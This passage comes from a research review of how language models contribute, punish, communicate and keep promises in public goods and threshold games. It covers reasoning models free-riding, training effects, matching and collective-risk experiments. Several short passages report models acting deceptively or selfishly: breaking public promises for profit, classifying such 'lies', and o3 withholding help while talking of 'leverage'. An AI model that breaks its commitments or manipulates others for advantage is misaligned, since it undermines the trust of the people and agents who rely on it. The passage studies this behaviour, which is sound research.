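With sanctions, a selfish agent should contribute if it expects enough punishment for free-riding. In a full group, contributing all 20 tokens costs the giver about 15, while six punishment tokens would take away 18. Free-riding is therefore a dominant strategy only within a single round of the institution without sanctions, and only if that institution has at least one other member.

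In the table, a free-rider is an agent that gave 5 tokens or fewer in a round. The last five rows are all OpenAI reasoning models, including o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Players | Mean contribution | Free-riders | Chose sanctions | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | – | 92.9% in the final periods | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 0% | 99.6% | 5 |
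| GPT-4o mini | 14.88 | 0% | 58.9% | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.34 | 0% | 98.5% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% | 97.5% | 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 5 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 1 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 5 |

Every model without reasoning training gave more on average than any reasoning model. But the paper title's term "free-riders" fits only some of the reasoning models. At medium effort, o3-mini always joined the sanctioning institution and never gave 5 tokens or fewer. Piedrahita and colleagues describe its play at low and medium effort as rigid, with contributions near half of the endowment whatever happened. That is less than GPT-4o gave, but o3-mini failed differently from o1-mini, whose contributions collapsed over the game.

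The three o3-mini settings are also the study's only comparison that changes the amount of reasoning while keeping the model the same. Average contributions rose with effort, from 9.28 to 11.07 to 12.57. At high effort, contributions were mostly very high or very low, with 66 percent at 15 tokens or more and 30 percent at 5 or fewer. That setting had a single run, as did o1-preview, which cost $55 per run compared with $0.28 for Llama. The seven agents in a run react to one another, so one run is only one observation of a group, and another group might have behaved quite differently.

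Higher contributions did not always lead to higher earnings. GPT-4o mini earned 41.4 tokens per round, less than o1-preview (43.5) and o3-mini at low effort (43.7), although it contributed far more. Punishment is the likely reason, because each punishment token destroys one of the punisher's tokens and three of the target's. GPT-4o mini assigned one punishment for every two rewards, while GPT-4o, which earned 48.1, assigned almost none. Every model rewarded more than it punished, unlike people in the original experiment, who punished more than they rewarded.

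Writing out reasons does not by itself make a model free-ride. The prompts asked every model to explain each contribution, and the models without reasoning training still contributed most of their tokens. GPT-4o contributed less often when Li and Shirado made it write out its steps, but their game had one round, no sanctions and no option to give part of the endowment.

### Training, memory and early losses

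Reasoning models usually differ from their counterparts in how developers trained them, so a drop in contributions may come from the training rather than the reasoning. *Coopshift* helps address this by comparing successive versions of the same models. It covers seven families of downloadable models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In each family, the base version has learned only to continue text, a second version has also learned from example replies, and a third has had further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds. The prompt stated that the goal was to maximize long-run points and that there was a 99 percent chance of another round. The models wrote a rationale before each choice.

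With the last 40 rounds visible and an MPCR of 0.8, base versions contributed in 59.8 percent of public goods decisions, versions trained on examples in 43.2 percent, and final versions in 42.2 percent. At an MPCR of 0.4, the figures were 57.2, 33.7 and 31.4 percent. Nearly all of the drop occurred before any training on preferences or rewards. The base versions may not have been more generous, though, because their rates hardly changed with the MPCR and were not far from the 50 percent that random choice would produce.

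A longer record of past rounds also lowered cooperation more in the trained versions than in the base versions. Averaged over six games, showing 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by 1.2 points in the base versions, 8.1 points after training on examples and 10.9 points in the final versions. The difference between the last two figures was small enough to be due to chance. In one family with seven versions, a later stage of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better answers, raised cooperation again, so this kind of training does not always change cooperation in the same direction.

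*Coopshift* extends *The Memory Curse* (2026), which named this loss of cooperation as the visible record grows. The earlier paper includes games in which the models answered without written reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when it saw one past round and 25 percent when it saw 80. Llama 3.3 70B contributed in at least 99.5 percent of public goods decisions at every record length. Cooperation can therefore collapse without written reasoning, and a long record does not always cause a collapse.

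*Coopshift* also tested whether the models work out the selfish choice. The researchers gave each version the same invented records and told it either that the round was the last or that another would almost certainly follow. Contributions averaged 73.7 percent in the final round and 73.2 percent otherwise. A selfish player gives nothing in a final round, so these small models were evidently not working out the selfish choice, even though training had made most of them less cooperative.

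*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* attributes free-riding to reasoning in a different game, where a group must contribute before the project returns anything. Llama 3 8B reached the profitable stage, while Qwen 2.5 7B tended to free-ride and its groups stalled. The study describes Qwen as strong in reasoning and Llama as strong in following instructions and in intuition. Comparing two models from different developers can't show that reasoning made the difference, and neither is a reasoning model in the sense used here. Qwen 2.5 7B was also the most generous of the six Qwen sizes in Teo's ordinary public goods game, so its free-riding here may have more to do with having to contribute before any return arrives. Mixed populations escaped the deadlock more often, and promises of specific amounts helped more than vague slogans.

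### Features inside a model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal activity that makes a model give. They studied Llama 3.1 8B with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many components, called features, that often correspond to recognizable meanings.

In the dictator game, the model gave away 46.4 percent of its money with a neutral prompt, 49.1 percent with a prompt that called it generous and 22.1 percent with one that called it selfish. The researchers picked out the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts and kept this difference across eight rewordings. They then checked which of these features were active on standard test questions that need several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics, and on ones that need quick judgments,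 such as whether a film review is positive.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers kept the generous prompt but replaced the activity of selected features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Doing this to the features linked to multi-step questions lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for features linked to quick judgments and 0.6 points for a random set of other features.

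The effect carried over to public goods games. The researchers combined the differences between generous and selfish activity into a single adjustment, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activity while the model played other games with a neutral prompt. In a four-player game with $20 each and an MPCR of 0.5, adding the adjustment raised contributions and subtracting it lowered them. In the trust game, where a player sends money that triples on the way to a partner who may return some, adding it raised the share sent from 16.4 to 43.2 percent, and subtracting it lowered the share to 2.8 percent. Answers to three short puzzles barely changed, so the adjustment didn't simply push every number up or down. But each puzzle has one correct answer, which may be harder to shift than a free choice of an amount.

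These findings count against the idea that the features a model uses for reasoning inherently favor selfish choices. The features that promote words such as "split" and "equal" were mostly among those linked to multi-step questions, while features that promote words such as "zero" and "minimal" appeared in both groups. But the model replied with only a number and wrote no reasoning, so the experiment can't show what happens during a long chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their labels describe when features are active and do not show that the model thinks as people do.

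### Explanations for the drop

A reasoning model may contribute less because it correctly works out that keeping its points would leave it with more. This fits the one-round game, if the model's goal is to earn points for itself and it expects no later rounds. It also fits one o1-mini agent's explanation for contributing nothing, which was that the institution it had joined had no means of enforcing cooperation.

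The dictator game is a problem for this account. The selfish choice is easier to find there, because the player doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do. Yet o1 gave away 42 percent on average and kept everything in only 16 percent of trials. DeepSeek R1 never contributed to the public good but gave away 28 percent as a dictator. Part of the contrast may come from the format, since the dictator game allows a compromise and the public goods game offered only two options. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) adds a case where helping others doesn't lower an agent's own payoff, so self-interest gives no reason to refuse. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 still withheld help and wrote about "leverage" and its bargaining position.

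If the models were recalling textbook answers, that would explain the dictator results better. Textbooks present free-riding as the solution to the public goods game and defection as the solution to the prisoner's dilemma, whereas the dictator game is best known for experiments in which people give. Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons the models gave for their contributions. GPT-4o found appeals to Nash equilibrium, the textbook concept for such solutions, in 35.9 percent of the reasons from groups where cooperation collapsed and in 3.6 percent from groups where it grew.

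The researchers also disguised the game as a community project in which members invest. Free-riding by o1-mini fell from 69.3 to 45.7 percent. They consider its behavior largely unchanged, but a drop of about a third is large, even though it comes from a single run. The drop does not clearly show recall, because the new prompt also mentioned the community's overall success as something to consider, and the disguise and this hint may each have raised contributions.

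Li and Shirado suggest that training is responsible. Developers train and test reasoning models on exams and contests in which success means beating others, and the models may carry that competitive behavior into games where everyone can gain. Training can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o's contributions fell when it merely wrote more reasoning steps. The high contribution rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking shows that a model can learn to reason and still cooperate. Training may well explain why Claude and Qwen reacted differently to turning reasoning on, but neither study could vary the training.

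The lack of a stated goal in the prompt probably matters most. In one trial with five reasoning steps, GPT-4o's last step was to account for uncertainty and maximize self-interest, although nothing in the prompt had told it to. The models that kept contributing often supplied the same goal. When GPT-4o analyzed the reasons for contributions where cooperation grew, it found payoff maximization in 84.5 percent of them. Llama 3.3 70B argued that a full contribution would maximize the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a full group, each token returns only 0.23 to the giver, so this argument is wrong for a single round unless rewards from other members make up the difference.

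Models without reasoning may therefore be generous partly because they make an arithmetic mistake, which reasoning corrects. If so, a reasoning model told to maximize the group's total should contribute everything, because it would do that calculation correctly too. Neither Li and Shirado nor Piedrahita and colleagues gave reasoning models that instruction.

### Newer models

All the models in the two main studies date from 2025 or earlier. Li and Shirado used one English wording and always listed contributing as the first option, which may have favored it. Piedrahita and colleagues tested reasoning models from only one developer.

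Current models seem to respond to incentives more than they free-ride out of habit. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compared Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 with older, non-reasoning models. The partner's strategy influenced the newer models more. In a harmony game, where cooperating is the best choice whatever the partner does, the newer models cooperated every time, while the older ones did not. The newer models behaved differently from one another in the last round of the main game. They also differ from the older models in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

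Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model, defected in the last round of the games run by Affonso, which also suggests that reasoning can lead models to free-ride. But across the 25 models in that study, the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than reasoning ability did.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) contradicts Piedrahita and colleagues. Across several games, versions of models with reasoning were on average no further from the group's best outcome than versions without it, and chain-of-thought prompting made no difference. Larger models did worse, while prompts to consider what the other players were thinking brought agents closer to the best outcome. But reasoning may still have reduced cooperation in the public goods game, because the comparison averages over games. In one of the other games, the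 group's result depends on its lowest contributor, so nobody gains by giving less than the rest, and 64 percent of play came near the group's best outcome. In the public goods game, only 2.4 percent did, which left little cooperation for reasoning to reduce.

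## How models respond to multipliers, matching and thresholds

Charities and public funds try to raise contributions by changing what a contribution achieves. A matching fund adds money to each donation, while a threshold lets a project go ahead only if donations reach a set total. The evidence on whether language models respond to such changes is mixed. Models tend to contribute more when the multiplier is higher, but in the most thorough threshold experiment, most models gave the same amount whether the risk of losing everything was 10 percent or 90 percent.

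### What a linear match does to the incentive

Take the four-player game with 20 tokens each, a multiplier of 1.6 and an MPCR of 0.4. Suppose that an outside fund adds k tokens to the pool for each token a player gives, and that the experimenter multiplies the fund's tokens too. A token from the player then puts 1 + k tokens into the pool, so the player gets back

private return = 0.4 × (1 + k)

A one-to-one match raises the return on each token given from 0.4 to 0.8 tokens, so the player still loses 0.2. The player breaks even when each token is matched with 1.5 more (k = 1.5) and gains 0.2 per token given with a two-to-one match.

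In general, the break-even match is n ÷ m − 1, so it rises with group size. With 100 players and the same multiplier, the fund would have to add 61.5 tokens to each token given. No ordinary match makes giving profitable for a selfish donor in a group that large. The break-even match is higher if the fund's tokens enter the pool after the multiplication. The return in the four-player game is then (1.6 + k) ÷ 4, and the player breaks even only at k = 2.4.

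A payoff-maximiser in a one-round game gives nothing if the match is below 1.5 and all 20 tokens if it is above. A one-to-one match would therefore have no effect on this player, but raising the match from 1.4 to 1.6 would increase the contribution from 0 to 20 tokens.

A conditional cooperator contributes more when it expects the other players to contribute more, so a match raises its contribution only if the match raises that expectation.

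A player with a fixed habit might give 10 tokens at every match rate. A player who wants the largest total for the group also gives the same amount at every rate, though that amount is all 20 tokens. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a case in which contributing helps nobody, where only the habitual player would still give.

Matching contributions at a rate of k has the same effect on players' earnings as increasing the multiplier by a factor of 1 + k. A one-to-one match at an MPCR of 0.4 therefore creates the same incentive as an MPCR of 0.8, so experiments that vary the multiplier give some idea of how models would respond to a match.

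### Higher multipliers

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) used three multipliers in a ten-round game with three players. Each player either contributed 10 tokens or kept them. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all now superseded. The table shows what players could gain or lose in each round.

| Multiplier | MPCR | Cost to a player of contributing | Gain to each player if all contribute |
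|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.37 | 6.3 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 2.9 | 0.97 | 0.3 | 19 |

Cooperation rose with the multiplier for all three models, in most rounds and in both languages tested, so the models weren't following a completely fixed habit. The rise isn't evidence that they were maximising their payoffs, because contributing reduced the player's own payoff at all three multipliers and the players knew when the game would end. The models behaved more like people, who give more when they lose less by giving and it does more good.

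Every prompt told the agent to maximize its own payoff, but also gave it a cooperative or a selfish personality. Selfish agents contributed in at most about 2 percent of decisions, so nearly all of the increase must have come from the cooperative agents, whose personality conflicted with the instruction to maximize their own payoff. An agent told only to protect a donor's money may not respond to a multiplier below the break-even point.

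The prompt included worked examples of the earnings, so a higher multiplier also put larger numbers in it. The same researchers tested the effect of number size separately in a prisoner's dilemma by multiplying every payoff by 0.1, 1 or 10. This scaling doesn't change each player's best choice, yet GPT-4o acted more selfishly as the payoffs shrank, while Mistral Large tended to defect more as they grew. When the multiplier changes, models may therefore be responding partly to the size of the numbers.

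The language of the prompt also affected cooperation. In English, cooperation tended to start higher and decline smoothly, while in Vietnamese it often fell steeply in the first few rounds and ended lower. The gap between the languages reached 29 percentage points among agents with the cooperative personality and was widest for GPT-4o. Huynh and colleagues conclude that English produced much more cooperation in every model, but in their results Mistral Large cooperated almost equally in both languages under the cooperative personality.

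They suggest that each language calls up different cultural norms from the training data. Misunderstanding is another possible cause. In the prisoner's dilemma with the smallest payoffs, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to misread the Vietnamese prompt and maximize penalties it should have minimized. Each model's averages also come from only six to ten runs. Still, two donors who give the same model the same instructions might contribute different amounts because one writes in English and the other in Vietnamese.

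Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, varied the MPCR to study whether groups of agents develop norms. After each round, they asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable, then included its answers in its next prompt. Twelve agents played 20 rounds in groups of four, with 10 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. In the main experiment, the questions raised average contributions by 0.58 tokens for GPT-4o mini, 0.93 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 1.02 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.39 for Mistral 7B. By contrast, people tend to give less when researchers ask about their expectations beforehand, according to Zelmer's synthesis.

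The researchers checked whether this result depended on the marginal per-capita return (MPCR). Across the three downloadable models, the questions raised contributions by 0.98 tokens at an MPCR of 0.4, by 1.06 at 0.5 and by 1.22 at 0.8. Chance could easily produce differences this large between the three increases.

The comparison shows only that the questions change contributions by about the same amount at each MPCR. It doesn't show whether the MPCR itself affects contributions. For example, agents might give 4 tokens without the questions and 5 with them at an MPCR of 0.4, and 7 and 8 tokens at 0.8. The questions would add 1 token at each MPCR, but agents would still give 3 more tokens at the higher one.

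*Coopshift* measured actual contributions. Its fully trained models contributed about 11 percentage points more often at a marginal per-capita return (MPCR) of 0.8 than at 0.4. A one-to-one match would also double the return, so this is the closest available estimate of the effect of matching, but it comes from small models that had been told to maximize their long-run points.

### A threshold with a known risk

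In the games described so far, each token contributed adds the same amount to the pool's value. In a game with a threshold, one token may determine whether the group gets anything, so a selfish player can have a good reason to contribute it.

A team with many of the same members, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the total reaches 120, the players keep whatever they haven't contributed. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability p. Nobody gets contributions back in either case. A player who gives x in total therefore earns, on average,

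- 40 − x if the group reaches 120
- (1 − p) × (40 − x) if it doesn't

If all six give 20, an equal share of the target, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody gives, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average, which is 36 at a risk of 10 percent and 4 at a risk of 90 percent. Average earnings are the same in both cases at a risk of 50 percent. The group earns the most on average by giving nothing when the risk is lower than that, and by giving exactly 120 when it is higher.

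At high risk, paying an equal share can also be the selfish choice. If the other five players will give 100 between them, a player facing a 90 percent risk can give 20 and keep 20, or give nothing and expect to keep 4. But a player who expects the others to fall far short of the target should give nothing at any risk below 100 percent, because the contribution would be lost without the target being met.

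In this game, contributing helps nobody when the risk of catastrophe is zero, when the group has already reached the target, or when it has fallen too far behind to catch up. Neither caution nor concern for the group can explain a contribution in these cases.

The researchers tested one model from each of five developers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Most are smaller or cheaper versions, the kind a company might use to run many agents. The Qwen and Grok versions don't use extended reasoning. In the first design, six copies of one model played ten games at each of 11 risk levels. The basic prompt didn't state the player's goal. In some later games, the researchers told the model that only its own final cash payoff mattered.

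| Player | No goal, no risk | Own payoff, no risk | Own payoff, 10% risk | Own payoff, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Without a stated goal, every model except Grok gave an average of roughly 20 units per player over the whole game at every positive risk. Their average contribution changed by at most 0.2 units when the risk crossed the level at which contributing becomes profitable. Four of the five models also gave when there was no risk. In Manfred Milinski and colleagues' original human experiment, which had the same rules, half of the groups reached the target at a risk of 90 percent and none did at 10 percent.

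Contributing at zero risk is strong evidence of habit, because the contributions achieved nothing. Contributing at 10 percent risk is weaker evidence, because a very cautious player might rather keep 20 units for certain than accept a small chance of ending with nothing. Huynh and colleagues accept that such caution could explain why contributions would not vary across the risk levels above zero.

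Stating the goal stopped most of the pointless giving by Claude and Gemini, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then gave little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. Grok kept giving nearly everything. The experiment included only one wording of the goal and no version that asked the model to maximize the group's earnings, so any explicit goal might have made the models think harder about the zero-risk case.

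Changes to the rest of the prompt made less difference to most models. The basic version called the pool a "climate account" and included two hints at an equal split. With neutral wording, four models still contributed when the risk was zero. Removing the hints left Claude, Gemini and GPT near 20 units, but raised Qwen's average from 18.4 to 34.7 and Grok's from 35.1 to 40, the whole endowment.

During some games, the researchers asked the models in separate requests whether giving an equal share or giving nothing would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions stayed almost the same. Asking a model to explain the incentives is therefore a poor way to predict how it will spend money.

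### Playing against fixed partners

Copies of a model that contribute equally might still be responding sensibly to partners who also give an equal share. To test this, Huynh and colleagues grouped each model with five scripted partners, which always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or copied the group's average. They showed the model its partners' past contributions but didn't tell it about the scripts.

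The model earns the most by giving nothing if its partners always give 0, because its 40 units can't reach the 120-unit target alone, or if they always give 4, because the group reaches the target without it. If its partners give 2 in every round, they contribute 100 units in total, so the model should contribute the remaining 20 if the risk is above 50 percent and nothing if it is below. The same holds for partners who copy the group, because they never move away from 2.

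The models played exactly optimally in 186 of the 1,000 games, and in all 186 an equal share was the best choice. An equal share was optimal in 300 games, counting those at a risk of 50 percent, where it tied for best. In the other 700, the best total contribution was zero, but every model gave something in every game.

This standard is harsh because a model that doesn't know its partners follow a script may reasonably give early on to see how they respond. Contributions made after the outcome was settled are a fairer test. The next table shows total units given, with those given after that point in parentheses.

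| Model | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 (0.0) | 4.5 (0.0) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 (0.2) | 10.9 (0.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 (0.1) | 15.3 (1.1) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29.9 (12.1) | 20.4 (8.1) |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 (11.1) | 32.9 (16.2) |

Claude, Gemini and GPT almost completely stopped contributing once their contributions could no longer affect the outcome, so their giving was not entirely a fixed habit. Qwen and Grok kept giving. Some of this continued giving may be due to arithmetic errors, because the prompt listed all past contributions without adding them up.

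Only Claude clearly behaved like a conditional cooperator, giving about twice as much to generous partners as to those who gave nothing. Qwen did the opposite. For every model except Grok, partner type explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions across the three scripts with fixed amounts. The risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5 percent. For a player who always chose the most profitable total, the risk would have explained half the variation.

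### Groups that just miss the target

Habits that look harmless in an ordinary public goods game can be costly when the group must reach a threshold. In groups of six Qwen copies, each copy typically gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. That is 90 percent of an equal share, but it leaves the group with 108 units, 12 short of the target. Qwen's groups reached the target in only 2 percent of games. Grok's groups always reached it but kept contributing afterwards. Averaged over all risk levels, Grok's players ended with 5 units, when the best possible average was 25.5.

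A single unreliable member can also cause a group of reliable ones to fail. Groups made up only of Gemini agents never missed the target, but when one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents gave exactly their share, so there was no surplus to cover a missing contribution. Groups of Claude or Grok agents usually gave more than they needed to and could cover the shortfall. Conversely, adding one Grok agent to five Qwen agents led to success in most games.

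Groups might miss the target more often if users choose whichever agent saves them the most money. At any risk below 100 percent, a player who gives less than the others in the group can expect to earn more than they do, whether or not the group reaches the target. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents copy the models with higher earnings. When the whole population was one group of six, Qwen became the most common model, and at a risk of 90 percent the expected success rate was 47 percent, compared with 76 percent for models chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. The simulation reused recorded earnings instead of running new games, and it assumed that new models rarely enter the population.

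### A threshold the players don't know

Players may also not know in advance how much a public project needs. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ten copies of Qwen 2.5 7B contribute up to 20 tokens each in each of 20 rounds to a project that pays nothing until total contributions reach 800 tokens. After that, it pays 400 tokens in every remaining round, split equally among the players. The prompt doesn't state the threshold or the size of the reward, but the players learn after each round how many tokens are still missing, so the threshold is unknown only in the first round.

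The group could reach 800 tokens by giving everything for four rounds. Each player would then receive 40 tokens a round from the project and could stop contributing. If these payments started in the fifth round, a player would end with 960 tokens, compared with 400 if nobody gave anything.

The experiment varied how many other players each agent could observe. It scored each group by its total earnings, with each round worth 5 percent less than the one before. Groups scored 3,628 when agents saw only the group's result and 2,793 when they could see every other player's past contributions. Under the stated rules, a group that never contributed would score about 2,570, and one that gave everything for four rounds and then stopped would score about 5,470. Groups that saw only the group's result therefore gained a little over a third of what the project could have added, while those with full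 information gained less than a tenth.

As observation links increased, the score fell to 3,057 at 40 links, recovered to 3,572 at a higher number and then dropped to its lowest value with full information. The researchers suggest that agents copy the low contributions they see, but that some information also helps a group coordinate on reaching the threshold. The recovery may be partly chance, because each setting had 12 groups and results differed widely between groups in the middle range. The scores also don't show how often groups reached the threshold, since a group that reaches it late can earn little more than one that never contributes. They do suggest that publishing every agent's contributions could discourage giving.

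### Matched donations

The best-known evidence on matching comes from human donors. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Dean Karlan and John List, 2007) reports a field experiment in which a US charity wrote to about 50,000 previous donors. Some letters offered no match, while others offered to match each dollar with one, two or three more. Offering a match raised the money received per letter by 19 percent and the probability of donating by 22 percent. The higher ratios brought in no more than the one-to-one match, even though a three-to-one match lets a donor deliver a dollar to the charity for 25 cents instead of 50.

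People in this experiment responded to whether a match was offered but not to its size. GPT-5.6 Luna responded similarly to risk when it had no stated goal, giving nothing at zero risk and an equal share at every positive risk. A model might therefore donate more when a match is offered but ignore the ratio, though a game about avoiding a catastrophe can't establish that.

No published experiment seems to give a language model money to donate and vary the match, or to place models in a quadratic funding round. The multiplier experiments are the closest substitute, but they omit several factors that could change the result.

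A higher multiplier raises both what the giver gets back and what the group gains. Someone who donates to a distant charity gets almost nothing back with or without a match, so the match changes only how much good a dollar does. A model that contributes more at a higher multiplier because it gets more back would not have that reason to respond to a charity's match, but a model that contributes to increase the total benefit would still have reason to respond.

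A match also comes from a funder, whereas a multiplier is a rule of the game. The donor may take the offer as a sign that a well-informed funder trusts the charity, or suspect that the funder would have given the money anyway. Matching funds are often limited, and once other donors have used them up, further donations are not matched. An agent that reads the conditions carefully might discount the match because of the limit or because the funder might have given anyway, while an agent that gives out of habit might overlook both.

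Public goods games usually offer one pool, while a donor in a funding round chooses among many projects, so a match can move money from one project to another without increasing the total. In quadratic funding, the match on a donation also depends on how many others give to the same project and how much, which a constant multiplier can't reproduce.

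## Whether punishment, talk and promises sustain contributions

People who share a public good usually support contributions by talking beforehand, making promises, punishing those who don't contribute, and signing agreements. Among language models, the most effective devices are rules that give a higher payoff for contributing than for withholding. Messages raised contributions in one experiment, but three of nine models broke every public promise they could profit from breaking. Punishment works very well among people but hasn't been proven to help among models.

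### Punishment

Suppose players in the game with four players, 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4 can pay 1 token to remove 3 from another player. If three players give 20 tokens and the fourth gives nothing, the fourth earns 12 tokens more than it would by contributing 20. The others must together spend 4 tokens to cancel that gain. If the free-rider gives 20 tokens in the next round, each of the other three receives 8 tokens more.

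A player who spent all 4 tokens alone would therefore come out ahead after one round. But the other two would receive the same 8 tokens without spending any, so each player would rather let someone else punish. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem, because punishment is itself a public good. In the last round, punishing doesn't benefit even the group, so selfish players never do it.

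People punish anyway, and in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups this more than doubled average contributions.

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had models play a similar game over ten rounds. Each group consisted of Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3, all now superseded. The prompt gave every agent the sole objective of maximizing its own score. After each round of contributions, agents could give up points to punish others, at the rate described above.

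The models contributed 48 percent of their tokens. The experiment had no ten-round version without punishment, so it can't show whether punishment raised contributions. At that contribution rate, each player would earn about 258 tokens over ten rounds before any punishment. These players ended with 184, so punishment probably destroyed about 73 tokens per player. If nobody had contributed or punished, each player would have ended with 200. Another set of 30 games with apparently the same rules ended at 212 tokens per player, only slightly more than 200.

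Some of the agents' written reasons suggest that agents punished too readily. One DeepSeek agent wanted to punish a player for giving 10 tokens when the others had given 12 to 15. In another game, a Qwen agent noted that it had been punished heavily despite giving about the average amount, and it contributed nothing in the last round. Other agents held back from punishing because they feared a cycle of retaliation. These few selected examples can't establish how often agents punished the wrong player.

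The sanctioning institution in the experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues provides no better evidence that punishment sustains contributions, because its members could also reward one another and did so more often than they punished.

### Messages before the choice

Game theorists call messages "cheap talk" if they cost nothing and aren't binding. In a single round of a public goods game, cheap talk shouldn't affect a selfish player, because giving nothing is still the dominant strategy. Messages should help when players want to do what everyone else does but don't know what that will be. In Zelmer's synthesis of experiments with people, contributions were higher when players could communicate.

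Madmoun and Lahlou first tested messages in a stag hunt, a game of this second kind. Each of four players hunts either stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each earns 10 points. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters earn nothing and the hare hunters earn 3. A player who expects the others to hunt stag therefore has no reason to hunt hare. In groups of four different models, cooperation was 0 percent without messages and 96.7 percent when each player could first broadcast one word, which was usually "stag".

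The researchers then added messages to the public goods game with punishment, using two multipliers.

| Multiplier | MPCR | Messages | Contribution rate | Reported earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.4 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

With a multiplier of 4 and four players, a player who contributes a token gets exactly one back, so free-riding has no advantage and the players only need to coordinate, much as in the stag hunt. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-preview also went from 0 to 100 percent cooperation in this version. The rise from 48 to 71 percent at the lower multiplier is better evidence about public goods, because the giver still loses 0.6 tokens on each one contributed.

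Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that talk lowered earnings at the lower multiplier because agents who signaled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. The earnings don't firmly support this. Four players who give everything at a multiplier of 4 earn 80 tokens each per round, so six rounds would pay 480 tokens and ten would pay 800. The games without messages must have been longer, because six rounds at a contribution rate of 55 percent would pay at most 318 tokens.

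If the games with messages lasted six rounds and the others ten, messages would have raised earnings at the lower multiplier from 18.4 to 21.3 tokens per round. Losses to punishment would then be about 7.3 tokens per player per round with or without messages. The difference in length is only an inference from the totals, but it would explain the figures without any extra punishment.

The study compared messages with a training curriculum, in which agents played simpler games before the ten-round game. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short lesson, which the researchers added to the agents' later prompts. Agents that went through the full curriculum earned 154 tokens, compared with 212 for agents with no training. Agents that received generic advice such as "Consider your options carefully" in place of the lessons earned 251.

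The problem was the lessons, which came from very short games where cooperation collapsed. One lesson was that immediate defection is the best choice when there is no punishment or communication. Agents then applied this advice to a longer game that did have punishment. With the full curriculum, 62 percent of the written reasons showed this pessimism, compared with under 5 percent with the generic advice. An agent that keeps notes from one funding round to the next could carry over a bad lesson in the same way.

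### Promises

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested how often nine models break promises to contribute. In each scenario, they gave a model the rules of a one-round game, the action it had publicly announced and the other players' announcements. The model then chose its real action in private. The researchers ran every possible combination of announcements for groups of three, four and five players, asked the model five times in each case and used its most common answer.

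They count any departure from the announcement as a lie and sort lies by their consequences, assuming that everyone else does what they announced.

| Category | Effect on the player who breaks the promise | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | Gains or unchanged |
| Selfish | Gains | Loses |
| Altruistic | Loses or unchanged | Gains |
| Sabotaging | Loses or unchanged | Loses or unchanged |

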